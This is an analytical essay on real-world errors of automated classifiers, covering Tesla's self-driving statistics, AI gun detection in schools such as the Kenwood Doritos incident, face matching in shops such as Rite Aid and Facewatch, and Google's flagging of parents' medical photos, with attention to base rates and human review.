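Tesla's main reply to its critics is that cars using FSD crash less often. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's recent figures for North America. In these figures, a major collision is one in which an airbag deploys.

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.1 to 5.7 million |
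| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | about 2.1 million |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | about 699,000 |

Tesla often claims that cars using FSD have about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. Critics object that this average mixes different definitions of a crash and different kinds of driving. A comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer because the cars are similar, and it reduces the advantage to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software if people use FSD on easier roads or switch it off when conditions get difficult.

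The figures also measure the car and its supervising driver together. If FSD heads for a red light and the driver brakes in time, the miles count as safe, although the software made a serious error. An overall average can hide a weakness in rare conditions. If 1% of miles were in fog and crashes per mile were ten times as frequent in fog, the total crash rate would be only 9% higher than if fog had no effect.

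Independent checks are difficult. In federal records, Teslas account for the large majority of US crashes involving Level 2 systems, the category that includes FSD, partly because they drive far more miles with such systems than rivals' cars do. The records also have gaps. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it was auditing the company's reporting because many crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crash.

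### Early accounts of a crash

Blaming a classifier for a crash requires knowing whether the software was controlling the car. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police he had switched on the self-driving software.

A month later the NTSB reported that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the feature. The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) concludes that the software was probably not at fault. The driver may have been telling the truth, since he could have switched FSD on and then overridden it. NHTSA is investigating the crash separately.

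Drivers can also press the wrong pedal without realising it. NHTSA has twice rejected petitions that blamed sudden acceleration in Teslas on an electronic fault, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. In the first case, the agency found that pedal errors caused every incident for which it had data from the car. In the second, it named driver error as the likely cause.

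In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Investigators had not yet confirmed that FSD was active, but could check this in the car's data logs. If he was asleep and FSD was on, the car may have failed to detect cones, flares and emergency lights, and its driver monitoring may also have failed.

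## Weapon detection in schools

A school's gun-detection cameras can only raise an alert, unlike a Tesla, which can brake by itself when it mistakes the moon for a traffic light. Several people have to judge the alert before anything happens to a student. They can correct the software's mistakes, but they can also repeat them or miss a correction a colleague has already made.

### From a camera frame to a police call

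Companies such as Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell software that analyzes video from a school's existing cameras. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* explains that the software labels each object in a frame, for example as a dog, a person or a possible gun. Baltimore County's version searches the frames for people and the objects around them, according to The Banner. If the score for "gun" is above the threshold, the software sends the image to the vendor's monitoring staff, who forward it if they agree that it shows a gun.

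The next step depends on the customer. Undark describes systems that automatically alert the local police once the vendor's staff have approved an image, supposedly within five seconds. In Baltimore County, the district's own safety staff are supposed to review the image first. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts for information only, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The district says Omnilert uses over 7,000 of its cameras, while the state's Inspector General for Education says 9,500.

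A gun can be tiny in images from a school camera. Suppose the camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a 90-degree field of view. At a distance of 20 metres, the image shows an area 40 metres wide, so a 20 cm pistol is about 10 pixels long. A phone or a folded crisp packet may be about the same size.

A single frame also leaves out the seconds before it, when the person may have been eating from the object, and what he does with it next. The software may have the camera's location, but this helps only if it also has the information that football players wait on those benches for a lift home. Some of these gaps are smaller in practice. According to Undark, such systems analyse movements and situations as well as shapes, so they may combine several frames. Omnilert also sends its customers a short video with the image.

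### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, then 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had a packet of Cool Ranch Doritos.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
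| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The four students sued in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports the following further allegations from their complaint. The software scored the image at 90%, and Omnilert's monitoring team approved it. The police sent officers at 7:21, and at least six cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

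Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy organisation, points out that the safety staff had followed the protocol by not calling the police. The failure came afterwards, when the principal missed the cancellation. According to the inspector general's account, as described by The Banner, she opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Someone using a phone to zoom in on a student's hand could overlook a new text message. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to contact safety staff and the police had told her that the school grounds were clear.

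The enlarged picture is a weaker explanation if the complaint's times are right. The complaint alleges that she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, when both messages should already have been on her phone. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports that one of the students' lawyers says she overrode the cancellation. That would mean she knew about the cancellation, which the district and the inspector general's account both contradict. No court has decided between these versions.

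Some doubt about the object also failed to reach the responding officers. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, says the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, but the officers responded to a report of a person with a weapon. The suit claims that they had the picture of Allen but didn't review it before drawing their guns.

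The timing of the cancellation matters for deciding who was at fault, and sources disagree about it. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places it after the police search. The district's timeline and the complaint both place it before the principal's report, and their agreement is good evidence because the two parties are now opponents in court.

### Why the packet looked like a gun

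Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, blamed the unusual lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it. But the inspector general blamed only Allen's grip, and wrote that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat".

According to the inspector general, the object stuck out a little past Allen's fingers, at a slight angle, near his hip or pocket. Allen says he put the packet in his pocket when he finished eating. The software may therefore have flagged him as he put it away, a movement that could look much the same with a small pistol. This is an inference from two separate descriptions, and outsiders can't check it because Omnilert says its privacy policy prevents it from sharing the image.

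Mitchell said that most people would think the object looks like a gun, even if they knew it wasn't one. Allen, whom police had shown the picture, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." The three officials who cancelled the alert within two minutes recognised the packet, and they are more neutral witnesses than Mitchell or Allen. They may have had an advantage over Omnilert's reviewer because they had video as well as the image, and a few seconds of movement can show that an object bends or crumples.

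### Whether the system worked as designed

Omnilert told CBS News after the incident that its system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. Myriam Rogers, the district's superintendent at the time, agreed that it had worked as it was supposed to. Responding to the lawsuit, the company told WMAR-2 that what happened to the students shouldn't have happened. It said it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It also said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

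A tool can reasonably produce many false alerts if each one takes little effort to check. The rule for weighing errors in a car's braking also applies here, but each action has its own threshold. Suppose that missing a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as reviewing a harmless image, and that sending armed police to a harmless student is 250 times as bad as that review. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of a gun is above 0.1%, and an armed response if it is above 20%. These ratios are invented, but any plausible ones would give a much higher threshold for sending police than for reviewing an image.

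The alerts in Baltimore County are far too unreliable to justify an armed response. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the suit cites an inspector general's finding that more than 99% were false positives. Even if the finding means only that fewer than 1% required a call to the police, an unreviewed alert is a poor reason to send armed officers.

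Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. With 7,000 cameras, that would be one per camera about every 19 months. The software could therefore classify nearly every frame correctly even if nearly all of its alerts were false. If Omnilert's team checks all alerts before forwarding them, as it did with this one, human reviewers also failed to catch those false alerts.

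The company's defence is therefore fairly convincing for the software but not for its monitoring team, which is part of the design and is supposed to stop harmless images from reaching the school. Mitchell said the team had "verified" the Kenwood image. A principal has more reason to act on a verified alert than on a request to check a blurry object.

Omnilert's marketing also set higher expectations. The New Republic quotes a claim that the software distinguishes guns from objects such as phones and hand tools, to "diminish false positives". Even if that is true of most phones and tools, a school that relied on the claim might not have prepared for a dozen false alerts a day.

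### Fifteen people with the same alert

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. A cancellation works only if everyone who might act on the alert notices it. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of missing the notice, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 15 people misses it is then

$$1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 26\%$$

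compared with about 6% for three people. Not every recipient who misses a cancellation will call the police, but more recipients create more opportunities for it.

Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs school safety there, told The Banner that principals aren't security experts and that limiting who receives alerts prevents miscommunication. He also said his district had seen no false positives. That may depend on what he counts as a false positive, because he described contacting parents when software had flagged children with toy weapons. Charles County is also smaller than Baltimore County, so its record is weak evidence that its procedure would work equally well there.

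The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a finding that the district loses control over the notifications once the police are involved. Investigators heard that principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but the district had no attendance logs to prove it. The district has since retrained its administrators and accepted the recommendations.

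Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes the complaint's charge that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This is overstated, because the district had a review procedure and its staff used it correctly. *Omnilert*, a web page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, more narrowly alleges gaps in how officials communicated the cancellation and acted on it, which fits the timeline better. The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures.

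### The question of racial bias

All four students are Black. The inspector general had received complaints that the software flagged students of colour more often than others, and concluded that it "did not show any bias". According to The Banner, the inspector general reasoned that the software considers a moving object, not a person's race or gender.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group. For example, the contrast between a hand and a dark object depends partly on skin colour, and a detector trained on few pictures of dark-skinned hands might do worse with them. A better test would compare the rate of false alerts for students of different races who hold similar objects in similar light. The same objection applies to a similar argument from ZeroEyes, which told Undark that its product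 has no risk of bias from skin colour because the platform stores no biometric data and does no facial recognition.

People can also introduce bias when they respond to an alert. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that the software picks out Black people, but he also asks whether the principal would have contacted the authorities about white students. Engel said that the same failures would probably not have happened to four white boys. Neither the inspector general's finding about the software nor a single incident is enough to establish whether race affected the response.

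### A clarinet and the people who checked it

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes' software flagged a student who was carrying a clarinet (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). Under the company's procedure, human analysts confirm an alert before they notify a school or the police, so at least one analyst presumably approved the image.

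The principal wrote to parents that there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". Her message implies that the student held the clarinet like a gun. If so, the pose was misleading to people as well as to software, and the missing context was that the student was playing. The district called the system an effective deterrent but gave no figures on confirmed threats. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but that total doesn't show how many of its alerts are wrong.

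Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and was shown a suggested rating for each, supposedly from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
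|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The exact figures don't apply to schools, since rating a mammogram is a subtler task than recognising a clarinet. But they suggest that analysts will confirm harmless objects as guns more often when the images are already labelled as guns than when they are unlabelled.

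The Kenwood case gives mixed evidence of automation bias. The three officials rejected the software's label almost immediately. Omnilert's reviewer accepted it, but if the image did resemble a gun, someone viewing it without the software might have made the same mistake. A vendor could measure the bias by showing its reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged images without telling them which were flagged.

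Adding reviewers helps less when they all judge the same picture. If two people each wrongly confirm 10% of harmless images as weapons, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 1%. The real share will be higher, because a clarinet held at an angle that makes it look like a weapon is likely to mislead both of them. Showing the second reviewer a few seconds of video instead would make them less likely to repeat the first reviewer's mistakes.

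### The gun at Antioch High School

People can also rely on an automated system when it gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right but failed to announce a few events. These students responded correctly to 59% of those events, while students who had only the instruments responded correctly to 97%.

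On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself. Omnilert's software was active at the school but raised no alert. Mitchell told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the gunman had not brandished the weapon in view of one running gun detection.

On this account, the classifier never received a picture of the gun, so it didn't mislabel it. The company has since recommended that schools enable gun detection on all eligible cameras, which suggests that some at Antioch weren't running it. With more coverage, the system might have detected the gun in the cafeteria, but not while it was in a pocket or a bag. If the shooter drew it only as he began to fire, an alert five seconds later would have come 12 seconds before the last shot. The cameras are more useful when someone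 carries a visible gun for a while before shooting.

Antonyous Henin, a survivor of the Antioch High School shooting, has sued Omnilert, whose gun detection system raised no alarm in the incident. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes the suit as one of the first major legal challenges over AI gun detection in American schools. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, his complaint objects to marketing phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" and alleges that Omnilert added warnings about false alerts and the need for human verification only after the shooting.

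The magazine Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented school shootings. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that the detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how well they work in the field. Baltimore County's school and police officials have shown a county councillor examples in which they say Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but they haven't published the details.

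### Walk-through scanners

Evolv's scanners use electromagnetic fields to detect concealed weapons as pupils walk between two sensor posts at an entrance, and software classifies the signal. The scanner can therefore find a gun in a bag, as it did in one case mentioned by Undark, in which police arrested a student. But a laptop or a metal drink container can produce a signal similar to a weapon's. Reports often mention Evolv alongside the systems that search camera footage for guns. CBS News, for example, ends an article about Evolv in Baltimore's city schools with the Kenwood incident, without explaining that another company's system was responsible.

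In October 2022 a student brought a hunting knife through an Evolv scanner at a high school in Utica, New York, and later stabbed a classmate. Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS' new weapons detectors* (2023) reports that the victim accuses Evolv of deceiving the district about how well the scanners detect knives. His lawyers cite a test report that Evolv had presented as fully independent, although Evolv had paid for it and its executives were allowed to edit findings about poor knife detection. The victim also alleges that staff and police failed to operate the scanner properly, so the software may not have been the only cause. Evolv said it had worked with the district to understand what happened, but wouldn't comment on the lawsuit.

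The FTC alleged in 2024 that Evolv's scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. Under the settlement, Evolv may not make unsupported claims about its products and had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. Utica replaced its scanners with ordinary metal detectors. A Texas district told a local news outlet that it was pleased with its Evolv system and would keep it (Off the Kuff, *Evolv sued over false advertising claims for its AI-aided weapons detection system*).

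Baltimore's roughly 4,200 alerts a day work out at about 155 per school each morning. A false alert there usually leads to a bag check, which is far less dangerous than an armed response. But staff who open bag after bag and find only laptops may search less carefully. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools in simulated luggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Weapons are far rarer than that in Baltimore, where the scanners had found one BB gun in the school year of the CBS report.

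Alison Perkins-Cohen, the city schools' chief of staff, said the scanners aren't identifying many weapons, so they seem to act as a deterrent. But the scanners would also identify few weapons if they missed many, or if hardly anyone had brought weapons to school even before they were installed. To tell these explanations apart, the district could compare how many weapons staff found inside its schools before and after it installed the scanners, and send test weapons through the entrances to measure how many get past.

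## Face matching in shops

Unlike gun detection, which looks for a type of object, face matching in shops requires software to recognise particular people, very few of whom will come in on a given day. The watchlist may contain thousands of faces, and each one adds a chance that the software will mistake an innocent shopper for a thief.

### Comparing one face with thousands

The software first finds a face in the camera image. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. A common measure of the similarity between two lists, $a$ and $b$, is

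$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they have little in common.

The watchlist stores a list of numbers describing the face in each picture. The software produces the same kind of list for a shopper's face, compares it with all the stored lists and picks the closest. If the similarity is above the threshold, the software alerts staff.

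This design can return "nobody", which a softmax classifier can't. But someone on the watchlist is always the closest match, even if the shopper looks nothing like them, so only the threshold prevents a false alert. The score measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person, so an identical twin would get a very high score.

A phone that unlocks with its owner's face makes one comparison, while a shop makes one for every face on its watchlist. If $f$ is the chance that pictures of two different people pass the threshold, and the watchlist has $N$ faces, an innocent shopper's chance of at least one false match is

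$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

With $f$ at 1 in 100,000, the chance grows like this:

| Faces on the watchlist | Chance of a false match per innocent shopper |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. A shopper who resembles one person on the list may well resemble several, so the same number of false matches would affect fewer shoppers. To reduce the risk to one shopper in 1,000 with 20,000 faces on the list, $f$ would have to be about 1 in 20 million. Raising the threshold can achieve that, but the system would then miss more of the people who are on the list.

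### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid used face matching from 2012 to 2020 to keep people it suspected of crimes out of its stores. The FTC (2023) describes the system in a court complaint that quotes the company's internal presentations and contracts. Rite Aid disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

The company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". It enrolled at least tens of thousands of people and generally kept their pictures indefinitely. Each face added to a shared list raises the risk of a false match for every innocent shopper the software checks against it.

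Many of the pictures were poor. Rite Aid's rules required even lighting, both ears visible, no glasses and a neutral expression, but staff enrolled stills from security cameras, phone photographs and even photographs of video monitors. One employee told the vendor that most of the enrolled images from the system's cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night. Such pictures differ from those used in good test conditions. An executive blamed a single picture, which carried an instruction to contact the police, for "dozens of false alerts" on the day staff uploaded it.

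Employees received each alert on their phones, generally with both pictures and an instruction but no match score. A match just above the threshold therefore looked the same as a much stronger one. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

Showing staff the confidence score might have helped them spot weak matches, but it can also make a mistake more convincing. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023), Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, mentions a Detroit skating rink that turned away a teenager after its system matched her, with 97% confidence, to someone who had been in a fight there. She had never been to the rink before.

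At Rite Aid, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother told the company that she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught. In another case, the system matched a Black woman with a picture of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. Most alerts included both pictures. If this one did, the staff trusted the match despite the visible difference between them.

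The FTC alleges that Rite Aid had no procedure for verifying matches, such as checking a shopper's identification. The company told staff to call out the name on the watchlist entry before asking anyone to leave, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked a shopper to leave because of a match with a nameless entry.

Employees also recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020. They recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of all alerts, so the true number is probably higher, and nobody can calculate the system's precision reliably.

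### One suspect in 130 stores

The strongest evidence of false matches comes from the times and places of the alerts. The FTC found several patterns that are hard to explain if the matches were right:

| Pattern | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| The store was over 100 miles from the one that enrolled the person | Over 5,000 in about eight months |
| The same person appeared in distant places within an implausibly short time | Over 2,000 in about eight months |
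| One person appeared in more than 130 stores within five days | Over 900 |
| A person enrolled in the Bronx in May 2020 appeared again by July, over 99% of the time in or near Los Angeles | Over 1,000 |

The Bronx picture caused nearly 5% of the system's alerts in that period. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of its alerts, and every recorded outcome was a "bad match". More than once, employees acted on matches to the person who had supposedly visited 130 stores, including by asking shoppers to leave.

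A person would use this context without thinking. Rite Aid or its vendors must have had most of it on file, since the FTC could later calculate the distances, but the system apparently didn't use it to stop alerts.

A plausibility check would divide the distance between two alerts for the same person by the time between them. New York and Los Angeles are about 3,900 km apart. An alert in each city within two hours would require a speed of almost 2,000 km/h, more than twice that of an airliner, so at least one must be wrong. The check can't identify which one, but it could withhold the second alert until somebody has compared the pictures. If the alerts are 24 hours apart, the person could have taken a flight, so the system should treat the match as doubtful rather than impossible.

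The system could also count the alerts each picture triggers. A picture that matches shoppers in dozens of stores within a few days is almost certainly a bad one, and the system could suspend it automatically.

Rite Aid could also have limited each store to a local watchlist. If 20,000 faces came from ten cities in equal numbers, each store would search only 2,000 of them. In the example above, this would cut the risk to an innocent shopper from 18% to about 2%. However, a store would no longer recognise a thief from another city.

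### Differences between neighbourhoods

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face matching were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, its mistakes would have disproportionately affected shoppers in those areas. The FTC notes that Rite Aid had prioritized what it called "urban" areas and stores along public transport routes.

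The FTC also alleges that accuracy differed between groups, but its evidence is indirect. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low scores than alerts in mainly white areas, as were matches to people with typically feminine names compared with typically masculine ones. Low-scoring alerts were more often false. The FTC's press release goes further, stating that the system was more likely to generate false positives in Black and Asian communities. That is a reasonable inference from the scores, but not a measured error rate, which would have required reliable records of whether alerts were correct.

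The cause is even less certain. The software may have been worse at distinguishing Black and Asian faces, but dimmer lighting, poorer cameras or worse watchlist pictures could also have produced more low scores. The shoppers who set off the alerts may not have belonged to the area's largest ethnic group. Rite Aid never tested whether accuracy varied by race or gender. The FTC replaces the first vendor's name with a placeholder when quoting the contract, so readers can't look up independent tests of that product.

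Evidence from other systems makes the software a plausible cause. Bedoya cites a 2019 report in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found demographic differences in most of the face-recognition algorithms it evaluated. He also cites a 2019 study of 11 commercial systems in which demographics affected the scores. According to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026), the UK's Home Office has acknowledged that facial recognition cameras misidentify Black and Asian people more often than white people, and women more often than men. The NIST results are seven years old, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is in the software shops use now.

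A long watchlist can turn a small difference per comparison into a large one per visit. Suppose $f$ is 1 in 100,000 for one group and three times as high for another. With 20,000 faces on the watchlist, about 18% of innocent shoppers in the first group and 45% in the second would get a false match. The shop could reduce the gap by raising the threshold for everyone.

### Rite Aid's reply and the settlement

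Rite Aid replied that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about face matching. It described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and pointed out that it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began to investigate. When it stopped is relevant to how responsibly the company behaved, but doesn't answer the evidence of false matches. "Pilot" is also an odd description of a system that the FTC says ran for about eight years in hundreds of stores.

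Rite Aid and the FTC settled, and a judge signed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) in February 2024. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bans the company from using facial recognition in its stores or online shops for five years, and requires it to delete the pictures it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them.

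If Rite Aid later uses a biometric security system, it must test the system every year under realistic conditions and check whether errors differ between demographic groups. At least once a month, it must also look for pictures that have led to two or more wrong results and remove them. Under this rule, Rite Aid would probably have removed the Bronx picture if staff had recorded the bad matches.

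### Facewatch in British shops

Over 125 UK retailers use Facewatch, a face-matching service with a claimed accuracy of 99.98%. Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* attributes this figure to two algorithms combined with human review. Facewatch sent shops more than 50,000 alerts in March 2026, according to Retail Systems' *Retailers' AI facial recognition technology 'falsely accusing' shoppers of theft*.

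The 99.98% accuracy figure is difficult to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. If 99.98% of alerts are correct, 50,000 alerts a month would include about ten mistakes. If 99.98% of innocent shoppers pass without an alert, one in 5,000 is wrongly flagged, or 200 for every million visits.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) that it has been in contact with 21 people whom shops had wrongly flagged over the past year. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) describes Ian Clayton, 67, who complained of a false accusation after staff at a Home Bargains store asked him to leave in February. The more favourable reading of the 99.98% figure would allow about 120 mistakes a year at March's volume, so 21 known cases don't disprove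 even that reading, but many errors probably go unreported.

A correct match can also lead to a wrong accusation. The alert is unjust if the shop has put an innocent person on its watchlist, and a former security guard told the Guardian that shops had done this for "malicious reasons". Staff may also approach the wrong customer after a correct alert. Retail Gazette reports that Sainsbury's, a supermarket chain, gave this explanation for an incident at its Elephant and Castle store in London.

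Sainsbury's gave a similar explanation in August 2026, when staff in East Dulwich told Matt Arnold to leave although he had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's apologised, suspended the system at that store and blamed staff for mishandling a valid alert. The alert picture and the store's footage could confirm this. If Sainsbury's is right, the two cases are evidence against the safety of the whole procedure, which is supposed to include a review by a trained manager, but not against the software's accuracy.

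Facewatch also plans to alert the police directly when the most serious offenders enter a shop. Biometric Update reports that the company's alerts now take up to four seconds, down from an average of nine in January. If those four seconds include the human review, the reviewer has very little time to compare two faces.

### The Foodstuffs trial in New Zealand

New Zealand has better public data, because the country's privacy commissioner monitored a trial by the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island. It ran in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* gives these totals:

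| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Face scans, including repeat scans of the same people | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 |

About 69% of the alerts were therefore confirmed matches. Even if the other 534 were all false, that would be only one false alert per 423,000 scans. The rate per shopper would be higher, because the cameras could scan the same person many times. Precision could be below 69% if staff wrongly confirmed some matches.

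Estimates of how often the checks failed range from 0.7% to 6.7% of alerts. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen cites up to 13 cases from the full inquiry report in which staff approached someone without the required check by two people, or later found they had the wrong person. She adds 104 cases with incomplete or unclear notes, for a total of 117 potential failures among 1,736 alerts. The 6.7% figure is an upper limit, since an incomplete note doesn't mean that staff made a mistake. Sagen also reports that Foodstuffs hadn't checked its watchlist for poor images before the trial, which contributed to one serious misidentification.

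The company's evaluators estimated that the system reduced serious harm by 16%, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). Sagen objects that the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators had to rely on changes over time, which could have other causes. The commissioner concluded that the trial was effective and lawful, but that Foodstuffs needed to make improvements before using the system permanently or in more stores.

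In his office's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the Privacy Commissioner also warned that the technology lacks training data for New Zealand's population. He required human checks because he couldn't be fully confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly. The trial provides little evidence about whether it did. Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation, knew the ethnicity of only one of five people staff had misidentified. She was a Māori woman in Rotorua, and the supermarket banned her even though she had shown staff her identification.

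## Photo labelling and image moderation

Online platforms look for child abuse images partly by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. Microsoft released the best-known tool for this, PhotoDNA, in 2009. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes how Google added a classifier in 2018 to detect abuse images that nobody had catalogued. Google also shared the classifier with other companies, including Facebook.

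### Fingerprints and classifiers

A much simpler fingerprint than PhotoDNA's shows how matching works.

1. The software shrinks a picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. It writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 digits.
3. It counts how many digits differ from those of each stored fingerprint, and reports a match if there are, say, five differences or fewer.

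Resizing or slightly brightening a picture usually changes few of the digits. If the digits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, the chance of a false match with one stored fingerprint would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{64}{k} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-13}$$

With a million stored fingerprints, an innocent picture would have about a one in two million chance of matching any of them. Real pictures are less random than coin tosses (the sky is usually bright and at the top), so this simple scheme would produce false matches more often than that.

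Fingerprint matching only has to establish that an upload is the same as a stored image that somebody has already judged to show abuse. The uploader's reasons also matter much less, because the image already records a crime. But matching can't find new images, including those of children whose abuse nobody has discovered yet. The New York Times calls the classifier a bigger breakthrough than PhotoDNA because it can find these images. To do this, it has to work out from the pixels what any new picture shows, including a family's own photographs.

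### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom The New York Times calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to keep track of the problem. A nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation the next morning, and Mark's wife sent some to her phone to upload for the doctor. Mark's phone also backed up the pictures to Google, whose classifier flagged them.

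Two days later Google disabled his account. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. His phone plan was with Google too, so he also lost his number and could no longer receive the security codes he needed for other accounts. Google reports such images to a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as federal law requires. The San Francisco police obtained everything in his account and concluded that "no crime occurred". The investigator had tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account.

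Google disabled the account of a second father, Cassio in Houston, a day after Mark's. He had taken pictures of his son's infection at a paediatrician's request. A detective cleared Cassio after reading his messages to the paediatrician, but Google didn't restore his account either.

Those messages were the missing context: they existed, but Google's classifier judged the pictures without them. If $x$ is the picture and $c$ the circumstances, such as who took it and why, the best possible score for abuse is

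$$P(\text{abuse} \mid x) = \sum_c P(\text{abuse} \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x)$$

When the circumstances are known, the first factor is usually close to 0 or 1. A better image model can improve only the estimate of the second factor, which is how often a picture like this comes from each set of circumstances. If most pictures of a certain kind come from abusers, even the best possible classifier will be wrong about the worried parents who take similar ones. More training pictures wouldn't correct this error, just as they wouldn't help a classifier tell whether a glass holds water or vodka.

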